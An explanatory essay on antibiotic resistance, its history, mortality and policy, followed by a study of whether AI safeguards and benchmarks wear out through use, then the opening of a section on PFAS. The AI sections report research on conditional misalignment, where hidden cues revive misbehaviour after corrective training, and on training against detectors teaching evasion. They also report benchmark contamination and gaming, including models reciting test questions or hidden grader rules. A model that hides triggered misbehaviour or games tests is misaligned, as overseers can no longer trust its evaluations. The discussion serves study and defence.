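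Now suppose that doctors stop using the drug when resistant bacteria outnumber their rivals 99 to 1. Without the antibiotic, resistant bacteria often grow a little more slowly than their rivals, which biologists call a fitness cost. If this reduces the ratio by 1 percent per generation, s is −0.01. To fall from 99:1 to 1:99, the ratio has to shrink by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. That takes ln(9,801)/0.01, or about 920 generations, which is 46 times as long as the rise took. If resistance doesn't slow growth, s is zero and the ratio never falls.

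Bacteria in the laboratory can go through about ten generations a day. In *The chemotherapeutic drug methotrexate selects for antibiotic resistance*, which found that a cancer drug can also favour resistant bacteria, researchers diluted their cultures a thousandfold every day and let them grow back, which takes about ten doublings. At this pace, the rise in the first example would take two days and the fall in the second about three months.

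Outside the laboratory, the formula is only a rough guide. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* explains that s stays constant if the two strains do not affect each other and crowding does not change which has the advantage. The formula also leaves out resistant bacteria that arrive from elsewhere and genes that pass from one strain to the other. But it explains why resistance can appear quickly and disappear slowly, because the drug often favors resistant bacteria much more strongly than the fitness cost holds them back.

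### What happens when people stop using a drug

Doctors in Britain wrote about 3 million sulphonamide prescriptions in 1991 and only 77,000 in 1999, a fall of about 98 percent. Yet resistance in *E. coli* was still high in 1999 and in 2004. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) reviews this case along with others that had quite different results.

| Place and drug | Change in use | Resistance |
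|---|---|---|
| Britain, sulphonamides | Down 98% in the 1990s | No change in *E. coli* |
| One Swedish county, trimethoprim | Down about 85% for two years | Slightly lower |
| Finland, macrolides | Down by about half in the 1990s | From 19% in 1993 to 8.6% in 1996, in one group of streptococci |
| Denmark, avoparcin in chickens | Ban in 1995 | From about 75% to 5% or less in a few years |
| China, colistin in pigs | Ban in 2017 | From nearly 50% in 2015 to under 5% in 2018 |

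Bans on farm drugs have the clearest record of reducing resistance, perhaps because they end most of the use at once. The Chinese figures are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because resistance had started to fall before the ban, for unknown reasons. Malaria parasites, though not bacteria, evolve resistance in the same way and can also become susceptible again. Malawi stopped using the drug chloroquine in 1993, and resistance to it largely disappeared over the next ten years.

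The British cut may have failed for several reasons. Resistance to sulphonamides may not put *E. coli* at a disadvantage, or later mutations may have removed the disadvantage. Vets also kept using the drugs. *Genomic Microbial Epidemiology Is Needed to Comprehend the Global Problem* points out that sulphonamide resistance genes tend to travel with genes for resistance to ampicillin, streptomycin and trimethoprim. Prescribing ampicillin instead of a sulphonamide could therefore have helped sulphonamide resistance persist.

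Pennings deliberately collected successes, and says so. Researchers are also less likely to publish interventions that failed, so the table can't be used to estimate a success rate. It does show that resistance can be reversed, and that even a near-total halt in prescribing doesn't guarantee reversal.

Resistance can also be reduced without using less of a drug. In the early 1990s, nearly 20 percent of tuberculosis cases in New York City were resistant to several drugs. The city hired health workers to watch patients take their pills every day, and it improved infection control in hospitals, shelters and the jail on Rikers Island. Patients took more of their medicine, and the share of cases that were resistant fell.

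### Warnings and rules, 1942 to 1969

Doctors first saw penicillin-resistant infections in 1942, during early clinical trials, according to Stewart's case study comparing this history with AI. The bacterium was *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections. Resistance had therefore already begun when Alexander Fleming described it in his Nobel lecture on December 11, 1945.

Near the end of *Penicillin*, a lecture mostly about moulds and culture plates, Fleming (1945) warned about underdosing. He saw little danger in an overdose, because penicillin is hardly poisonous, but he worried about doses too small to kill the bacteria. He illustrated the moral, "If you use penicillin, use enough," with an imagined Mr. X, who has a sore throat, buys penicillin in a shop and takes too little. The streptococci in his throat become resistant, and his wife catches them and develops pneumonia.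 Penicillin fails to cure her, and she dies.

This took some foresight in 1945, when doctors gave most penicillin by injection in hospitals. An oral version did not go on sale until 1951. One physician wrote in 1944 that the need for injections would prevent self-treatment, and so make resistance less of a danger than it was with sulphonamides.

The British government acted quickly. It consulted Fleming and three other scientists, who all agreed that unrestricted sale would be a grave danger to public health, and Parliament passed the Penicillin Act in 1947 to control sales. One member objected that controlling a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug was a novel step. In the United States, penicillin was available only on prescription by 1953, and an official at the Food and Drug Administration gave resistance as one of the reasons. In the meantime, companies had put penicillin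 into snuff, lozenges, lipstick and toothpaste.

Farmers also began giving antibiotics to livestock, a use Fleming's warning had not mentioned. According to Undark's *AI Alone Won’t Solve the Problem of Antibiotic Resistance*, a New York laboratory discovered in late 1949 that low doses made livestock gain more weight on the same amount of feed. American regulators licensed antibiotic feeds in 1951. The British Parliament amended its rules to allow them in 1953, although one member asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". Members knew about the risk of resistance. Stewart cannot tell whether they weighed it sensibly on the evidence they had, predicted badly, or put short-term profit first.

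In 1969 the Swann report, written by a committee the British government had appointed, concluded that animal feed containing antibiotics was contributing to resistance and called for a partial ban. By then more than 80 percent of *S. aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin, both in and outside hospitals. For two decades this had seemed tolerable because new antibiotics kept arriving quickly, but discovery was slowing.

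Using antibiotics to make livestock grow faster is close to the worst case for selecting resistant bacteria, since it exposes huge numbers of animals to small doses for long periods. Undark reports that some countries, including the United States, have given as much as 65 percent of their antibiotics to livestock. Fleming foresaw the harm from low doses, but he pictured it coming from careless patients, not from deliberate use on farms.

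### What Fleming got wrong

Generations of doctors have concluded from the example of Mr. X that patients should always finish a course of antibiotics, because stopping early breeds resistance. The World Health Organization (WHO) was still giving this advice in 2016. *The antibiotic course has had its day* (Llewelyn, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, BMJ, 2017) argued that the advice has no good evidence behind it and may do harm.

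Their argument depends on where resistance arises. Fleming assumed that it arises in the bacteria the drug is meant to kill. This does happen with some infections, including tuberculosis and gonorrhoea, and is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. But most of the resistant bacteria that now cause concern in hospitals, such as *E. coli* and *S. aureus*, live harmlessly in or on healthy people most of the time. When someone takes an antibiotic for a chest infection, the drug also kills susceptible bacteria in the gut and on the skin, and resistant ones take their place. These may cause an infection months later or spread to another person. Each extra day of treatment prolongs this selection.

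The bacterium in Fleming's example, *Streptococcus pyogenes*, is the usual bacterial cause of a sore throat and has never become resistant to penicillin. Llewelyn and colleagues suspect that another early case also contributed to the idea of the long course. In 1941 Howard Florey's team in Oxford treated Albert Alexander, who had a severe staphylococcal infection, with all the penicillin they had. It was less than one day's dose by modern standards, and they made it last four days by recovering the drug from his urine. He improved, but died after the penicillin ran out. Nothing suggests that resistance was the cause.

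Llewelyn and colleagues found no clinical trial in which shorter treatment raised the risk of resistance in the common bacteria that now cause the most trouble. In trials on pneumonia caught in hospital, patients on shorter courses did as well as those on longer ones and had less resistance. Shorter treatment does sometimes cure fewer patients. Among children under two with ear infections, 84 percent recovered after ten days of treatment, compared with 66 percent after five.

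According to UCT's *Stopping antibiotic courses when the patient feels better* (2017), the South African Antibiotic Stewardship Programme replied that guidelines should not change until there was more evidence. The evidence on cure has since become strong for some infections. Johnson, Heriot and Jamrozik (2026), in *Ethics of Antibiotic Course Duration*, count 14 trials on pneumonia caught outside hospital, all finding that three to five days of treatment worked as well as longer courses. But they concede that there is still limited evidence that shorter courses reduce resistance. It seems fair to conclude that stopping early is not a main cause of resistance, but it is less certain how much shorter courses would reduce it.

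Fleming's worry about shops selling penicillin has more support. São Paulo restricted over-the-counter sales of antibiotics in November 2010. *Effect on Antimicrobial Resistance of a Policy Restricting Over-the-Counter Antimicrobial Sales* found that sales of six common drugs fell from 8.77 to 6.71 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants between 2010 and 2012, and that resistance to amoxicillin in *E. coli* began to drop in 2012. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Sales had also risen again to 7.65 by 2016.

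Fleming correctly predicted resistance, but his remedy, to use enough of the drug, encouraged doctors to treat most infections for longer, when they needed to use less.

### How many people die

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) gives the best current estimates. It attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistance, meaning that those people would have lived if the same infections had been treatable. A broader count of 4.71 million includes everyone who died of a resistant infection, even people whom a working drug might not have saved. For 2050, the paper forecasts 1.91 million deaths on the narrow definition and 8.22 million on the broad one.

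In November 2026, WHO repeated the forecast of 39 million deaths over 25 years, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). That is roughly 1.5 million deaths a year, so the forecast fits the narrow definition.

A much higher forecast, 10 million deaths a year by 2050, is widely known and comes from a review that the British prime minister commissioned in 2014. The review put deaths at the time at about 700,000 a year, but *Resistance proportions for eight priority antibiotic-bacterium combinations* notes that this total included malaria and HIV, which are not bacterial. In *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016) objected that estimates of present deaths were too unreliable to support a forecast. The newer forecast of deaths caused by resistance is about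 a fifth of the old figure. The broad forecast of 8.22 million is much closer, but it isn't limited to deaths caused by resistance. People still cite the 10 million figure, including Johnson and colleagues in their 2026 paper.

The newer estimates could be too low in some places. Researchers followed nearly 10,000 patients with two kinds of severe infection in 41 Asian hospitals and found that resistance accounted for 19.8 percent of the deaths, compared with the 10.5 percent implied by earlier modelling, according to Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*. The gap was widest in poorer countries. In the high-income hospitals, resistant infections were hardly deadlier than susceptible ones. The study is a good reason to distrust the models for hospitals in poor countries, but it doesn't justify doubling the estimate of deaths worldwide.

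Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by over 80 percent among people aged 70 and older. Naghavi and colleagues also estimate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Some of the people this would save need more antibiotics than they get now. The 92 million is more than twice the 39 million, so it must include many deaths that resistance does not directly cause.

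Cutting antibiotic use has a smaller benefit, at least at first. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) compares antibiotic use and resistance in 114 countries. It estimates that 10 percent less use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, about half a percent of all deaths from bacterial disease. This estimate is based on correlations between countries, so a country that cut its own use might not see the same effect.

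*Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026) reports that in a 2026 WHO survey, 183 countries had a plan to deal with antibiotic resistance but only 42 had funded theirs.

### Stewart's comparison with AI

Stewart wrote the case study for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It compares how people responded to the two risks, but does not address whether AI safeguards lose their effect as antibiotics do. Its five features come from Katja Grace's earlier study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons.

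| Feature | Antibiotic resistance in the 1940s | Stewart's view of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: how early did people act? | At least 20 years ahead, if the problem became urgent in the late 1960s | Similar lead time, but resistance grew unusually gradually |
| Novelty: had anyone faced such a threat? | Hardly; one person's use of a medicine had rarely endangered others | More novel |
| Scientific concern: did experts agree? | Yes, by the late 1940s | Much less agreement |
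| Complexity of prediction: how many steps had to be right? | Several, each fairly easy for a specialist | Harder, with less evidence and weaker theory |
| Feedback: could people learn from mistakes? | Within days in the laboratory, over years for policy | Much worse |

The entry on timing depends heavily on when one thinks the harm began. Stewart puts it in the late 1960s but admits there was no clear threshold. Most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals were resistant within a few years of 1945, so the harm could also be dated about twenty years earlier.

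On novelty, Stewart argues that researchers could study resistant bacteria in a dish but have no superhuman intelligence to study. This point was stronger in 2023, because researchers now experiment on models that outperform most people in some fields, although the results may not carry over to more capable models. The body of the study leaves the comparison of feedback partly open, because it depends on how fast AI develops. The study's conclusion that antibiotics had much better feedback is therefore more confident than its argument supports.

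The claim about scientific concern looks weak. For AI, Stewart relies on a 2022 survey in which 18 percent of machine learning experts said that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, was not a real problem or not an important one, so 82 percent did not dismiss it. There is no survey from the 1940s. The unanimous view that the minister reported to Parliament in 1947 came from four scientists, including Fleming, and four chosen experts will agree more easily than hundreds of survey respondents.

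Later evidence points to considerable concern about AI. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't establish what share of the field is worried, because its signatories are not a random sample and someone can want such tools without expecting a catastrophe.

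Scientists in the 1940s did share an account of the mechanism, which they could demonstrate in a laboratory. AI researchers disagree much more about how AI would cause harm. Stewart's claim is better supported if it is about agreement on the mechanism. But agreement in the 1940s did not lead to much research. Mary Barber, a bacteriologist who tested restrictions on antibiotic use inside a hospital, attracted little notice, and nobody seems to have measured resistance outside hospitals until 1957.

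Stewart offers these lessons tentatively, and a single history can't support much more. A celebrated scientist can sometimes persuade a government, as Fleming did in 1947, and legislators will sometimes regulate a danger that lies mostly in the future. But a financial incentive can undo an early success, and serious work may not begin until the harm is close.

The history of the Penicillin Act may be the most useful lesson for anyone planning safeguards. The Act dealt with the misuse that experts foresaw when Parliament passed it. Two years later, in 1949, somebody found a profitable new use for the same drugs, and within another four years Parliament had allowed it.

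## Whether AI safeguards and tests lose their effect through use

An AI safeguard or test could lose its effect through use, as antibiotics do, only if AI has a counterpart to resistant bacteria. That counterpart would have to come in different versions that pass on their traits, and some versions would have to get past the safeguard or test more often than others.

Four things in AI could plausibly adapt to safeguards and tests as bacteria adapt to antibiotics: the weights of a model during training, bad behaviour that survives corrective training, models that compete on the same tests, and human attackers. A developer can often go back to an earlier copy of a model or write a new test, whereas nobody can replace the world's *E. coli* with the strains of 1940.

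### Training and natural selection

Developers train models by gradient descent. The algorithm measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones, a number called the loss. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how steeply the loss rises as w rises, and η sets the size of the step.

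A toy model has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. Given the input 2, it should output 6, so the right weight is 3. If w starts at 1, the output is 2. The loss, which is the square of the error, is 16, and its slope with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate (η) of 0.05, the first step moves w to 1.8 and the second to 2.28. Gradient descent calculates each change from the slope, with no population and no deaths. A population evolving toward the same answer would have to produce variants at random, most of them no better, and wait for the better ones to outbreed the rest.

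People who compare training to evolution usually want to predict what goals an AI system will end up with. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection favoured only reproduction, yet humans use contraception. Training that rewards one thing may likewise produce a system that pursues another. Some critics reply that selective breeding is a closer comparison, because a breeder chooses the animals' surroundings and the traits to reward, much as a developer chooses the training data. On that view, dogs are an encouraging precedent. People have bred them for thousands of years to get on with humans, and the breeds that attack people unprovoked are mostly those bred for aggression.

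In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist points out that breeding also goes wrong. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae rather than insects that bred less. The optimist answers that those breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for, and that AI developers can specify the output they want for billions of examples, whereas evolution selects only for reproduction. The pessimist replies that a model trained to seem good to its developers will seem good to them whether or not it is good.

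Breeding is the better comparison for the question of who sets the goal, but it is hardly better on mechanism, since a breeder also depends on variation that arises by chance. For safeguards, the hens are a more useful example than the dogs, because the breeders got the result they measured through a trait they didn't want. Training a model against a detector can similarly teach it to avoid detection rather than stop the behaviour the detector is meant to catch.

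Neither comparison implies that a safeguard weakens with use. Bacteria evolve while patients are taking the drug, but using a finished model does not change its weights. Even a million requests for something forbidden would not make the model more likely to comply, unless the developer trained it further on those conversations.

A model's weights adapt during training, and later versions inherit them when a developer builds on that model. Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, described an example to Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. His team had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then filtered out any numbers associated with owls. A second model trained on the remaining sequences also came to prefer owls. The effect was strongest when both models were built from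 the same base model.

This is a little like a plasmid carrying resistance from one bacterium to another. But data passes between models only when somebody trains one on another's output, and a developer who notices the problem can go back to an earlier copy.

### Corrective training that leaves something behind

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also gave dangerous medical advice, lied and praised Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and others soon proposed remedies.

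*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) tested three of these remedies. The first is to mix the bad training data with good data, and the second is to train the model on good data afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that gives the bad behaviour an innocent explanation, in the hope that the model will not generalise from it.

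Most of the experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are no longer recent models, but the researchers repeated some on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, repeating each question 100 times, and used another AI model to judge the answers. Then they asked the questions again with a cue from the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python.

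One set of training data consisted of recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were normal. When GPT-4o was trained on a set with 20 percent fish dishes, it gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed "bored on a road trip" to "bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. Evans told Qureshi that a model trained this way might suggest stealing cargo from ships when asked about making money in the maritime industry.

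| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
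| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

To test inoculation prompting, the researchers used an existing data set that included 90 harmless questions, all in one distinctive format, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models trained on it gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question came in that format. The researchers then inoculated models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Of ten models, four never called themselves Hitler and three did so at most 1 percent of the time, unless the instruction was repeated after training, when the rate was close to 100 percent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the persona in every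 model, and only very similar wording revived it, so these figures are weak evidence about inoculation in general.

Fleming worried that too small a dose of penicillin would leave surviving bacteria. Some misbehaviour clearly survives in the model too, but unlike those bacteria it doesn't multiply. It stays in the model and appears when a prompt brings it out, and further training on good data made it rarer. A closer medical comparison might be an infection in tissue that the drug barely reaches, because training changes a model's behaviour in situations like those in the examples, and elsewhere only as far as the model generalises. Even this comparison fails for the Hitler experiment, in which the remedy made the bad behaviour more common than before under one particular prompt.

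Corrective training after the fact is the remedy most like a course of treatment, and it left the least misaligned behaviour behind. Whether 0.41 percent is small depends on how many people use the model. Evans told Qureshi that a 1-in-1,000 chance of really misaligned behaviour could do a lot of harm if a billion people used a chatbot every month. But most prompts wouldn't contain the cue.

The experiments were small, and none used full reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Two features of that kind of training seemed to help. Training one inoculated model on its own answers instead of another model's reduced its misalignment rate under the original instruction from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. A different model's rate fell from 18.4 to 3.1 percent when the training data included written reasoning. In a more realistic study at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid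 and colleagues gave a misaligned model safety training on chat-like prompts. Its misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where it carried out tasks as an agent.

Every copy of such a model inherits the leftover tendency, because it is in the weights. The developer could also introduce selection. A company that trains several versions and releases whichever does best on a standard safety test will favour a version whose faults the test misses. Dubiński and colleagues did not look for this effect, but a company would not have to do anything unusual to produce it. A developer can discard the model and retrain without the bad data, which a doctor cannot do with a patient's bacteria. But the developer first has to discover that something is wrong, and the researchers think someone who does not know the bad data is unlikely to guess the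 cue.

### Tests that models have already seen

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to compare AI models. It can stop being informative because its questions were in the models' training data, because developers have trained the models on very similar questions, or because all the best models do equally well.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls it "contamination" when a benchmark ends up in a model's training data. A simple check is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see how it continues. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the phrase exactly, it has very probably memorised the question.

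*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) used a stricter check on four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, and none of it had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced programming problems in their original order, including the typing error "examble".

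The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. ERNIE had also recited 80 percent of GSM8K, and it fell from first place to last when the scores were adjusted. The adjusted scores can be too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorised, or too lenient, because a model may have seen questions that it doesn't recite. The recitations are strong evidence that the questions were in the training data, but they don't establish whether anyone put them there deliberately.

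A longer-running case is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), researchers gave models a task's identifying label and a few details of the bug report, but no code. Each model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65 percent of the tasks, and could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18 percent.

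The 18 percent is stronger evidence, because a model can be familiar with popular software without having been trained on the benchmark. A 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found that models could name the right file up to 76 percent of the time in the benchmark and up to 53 percent outside it. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic has screened its results for memorised problems.

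Developers can also train a model towards a benchmark without using its questions. MaxxBench consists of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, with small changes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 percent on the original tasks and 62.5 percent on the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

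Kimi-K3.1-Pro also appears to have picked up rules from the hidden tests of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. On 14.3 percent of the tasks it stated a requirement that appeared only in those tests, compared with 1.6 percent for the earlier Kimi-K3. For one task, it listed the vocal ranges that the grader used for a piece of choral music. This alone isn't conclusive, because a model could guess singers' ranges, which are fairly standard. But in an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the model kept applying the old rule, which is hard to explain as a guess.

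Benchmarks fit the antibiotic analogy better than anything else in AI. Developers try many ways of training, keep the ones that score well, and copy one another's methods. The score is the selection pressure, and it favours anything that raises it, including training on leaked test questions. Developers who build on a published base model inherit its contamination along with its abilities.

When an AI test loses its effect through use, someone can write a new one. *SWE Atlas* consists of newly written programming tasks. It compared successful solutions with the reference ones and found too little overlap for word-for-word memorisation, but does not present this as proof that nothing had leaked. New antibiotics also made up for resistance for a while. Test writers have to keep writing new tests, but they have an advantage over drug companies because a test doesn't have to be safe for patients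 to take.

### When every model gets the same score

A benchmark can lose its value without any leak. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so similarly that the differences could be chance and the scores are close to the highest anyone has seen. To measure this, they compare the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the uncertainty in that gap:

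S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when this difference is small relative to SE, and close to 0 when it is large. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an S of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculate uncertainty. They treat each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model gets 90 percent on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best gets 88. Treating the test as if it had 100 questions makes SE about 4.4 percentage points and S about 0.82, so the test counts as highly saturated. If all 10,000 questions counted, SE would be about 0.44 points and S practically zero.

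When the researchers changed this setting, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, but their order changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count. The finding that longer tests are less saturated also follows partly from the formula itself.

Among benchmarks under two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those over five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer.

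Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news, since the leading models may all have mastered the task. If every model passes a mathematics test, for example, they may just have learned the mathematics. Antibiotics are different, because patients are worse off when a drug stops working. It is difficult to tell whether models have mastered a task or memorised the answers, and doing so requires fresh questions.

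### Attackers who learn

Human attackers can adapt too, and unlike bacteria they can plan. Good recent evidence comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, November 2026), a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The evidence concerns people who use AI to attack ordinary computer systems, not people trying to get around an AI model's own safeguards.

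Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run. However, the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

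The NCSC describes how an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This is closer to poor hygiene in a hospital than to resistant bacteria. If computer defences were failing as penicillin did, attackers would be getting into well-run organisations by methods that used to fail.

Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had made the same point three weeks earlier (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He added that AI was also helping defenders find and fix flaws faster, and that the makers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But David Chismon, who wrote the November post with two others, said that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026,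 *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

There are early signs of how selection might begin. Current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be designed to be stealthier. If defenders reliably block the noisy tools, criminals will probably keep and copy the quiet ones. The criminals and their software would then adapt, and other attackers would acquire the software and know-how, often without having met the people who developed them.

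Defenders can reverse part of this loss. A patch closes a flaw on every machine where it is installed, so attackers have to look for another. But defenders can't make attackers forget what they have learned, and they can't recall the open models that attackers use.

The finding that nothing was novel covers only one autumn and may not hold for long. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which followed in December, warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

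### Should people ration tests like antibiotics?

Antibiotic stewardship means prescribing antibiotics only when they are needed and holding some back for infections that nothing else will cure. The rationale is that an antibiotic's effectiveness is a shared resource that each use slightly depletes.

Suppose a course of antibiotics for a minor infection is worth $20 to the patient but adds $50 to the future cost of resistance, shared by a million people. The patient bears far less than a cent of that cost, so taking the drug makes sense for the patient even though everyone together loses $30. Prescribing rules are meant to correct this, but the British and Danish cases showed that they work better for some drugs and bacteria than for others.

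Public benchmarks create a similar incentive. A developer who trains a model on the questions gets a better ranking, but this spoils the test for everyone who wants to compare models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* explains that some test writers publish a unique string of characters with their questions so that developers can find those pages and remove them from their training data. This only works if developers want to remove them.

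Keeping the questions private prevents the simplest kind of leak, but a private test can still become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 70 percent right on an unlimited supply of questions, and tries them all on the same 100 hidden questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so if chance affects each version independently, the best of the 20 will score about 79 percent on average. Reporting that score would exaggerate the model's ability, even though the developer never saw the questions. On 100 new questions, the same version would probably score about 70 percent. It therefore makes sense to limit the number of attempts, for much the same reason as limiting antibiotic prescriptions.

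The comparison with antibiotics is still loose, because a test loses its effect when information about it gets out, whereas an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria whenever someone takes it, whether or not anybody learns from the result. An examiner who runs a model once on private computers and publishes only a rough score does little to weaken the test. This is harder with a hosted model, because the examiner has to send the questions to the provider's computers and trust the provider not to keep them.

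Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, and advise test writers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few for a firm conclusion. They also measured saturation by how closely the best models' scores cluster, and did not measure whether the questions had leaked. Secrecy can stop a model from memorising the answers, but it can't be expected to stop models from getting better at the task. They also recommend replacing some questions regularly, rotating the hidden ones, and deciding in advance when to retire a test, all of which seem sound.

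Reserve tests could also help with corrective training. If a developer trains a model to behave well on the questions in its safety test, passing that test afterwards is little evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Testing the model on kinds of situations left out of the training would be more informative, though it would still miss any cue that nobody had thought of.

Stewardship has drawbacks in both fields. Holding back an antibiotic can harm a patient who needs it, and keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to check it for faults. *Cross-Context Verification* reports that researchers looked at successful fixes in SWE-bench and found that for almost a third of them, the solution was already in the bug report or its comments. When OpenAI examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had failed, it blamed faulty tests for 59.4 percent of the failures. A private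 benchmark with faults like these could misrank models for years. Its owners can reduce that risk by letting a few independent reviewers see the questions while the test is in use, and by publishing all the questions once they retire it.

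## Why PFAS accumulate and what stopping their use achieves

When people stop using an antibiotic, susceptible bacteria sometimes outgrow the resistant ones and the drug works again. If every factory stopped making PFAS, by contrast, the total amount in soil and water would hardly change, although levels in people's blood would fall over the following years because the body slowly excretes them.

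### A bond that almost nothing breaks

PFAS molecules contain carbon atoms with fluorine attached where most organic molecules have hydrogen. Cousins, DeWitt and colleagues (2020) explain why these parts of the molecule are so hard to destroy. The carbon-fluorine bond is the strongest single bond in organic chemistry, and it gets shorter and stronger when one carbon atom holds several fluorines. Fluorine also pulls electrons towards itself, which keeps away many of the chemicals that would otherwise attack the carbon. This pull also strengthens the bonds between neighbouring carbon atoms.

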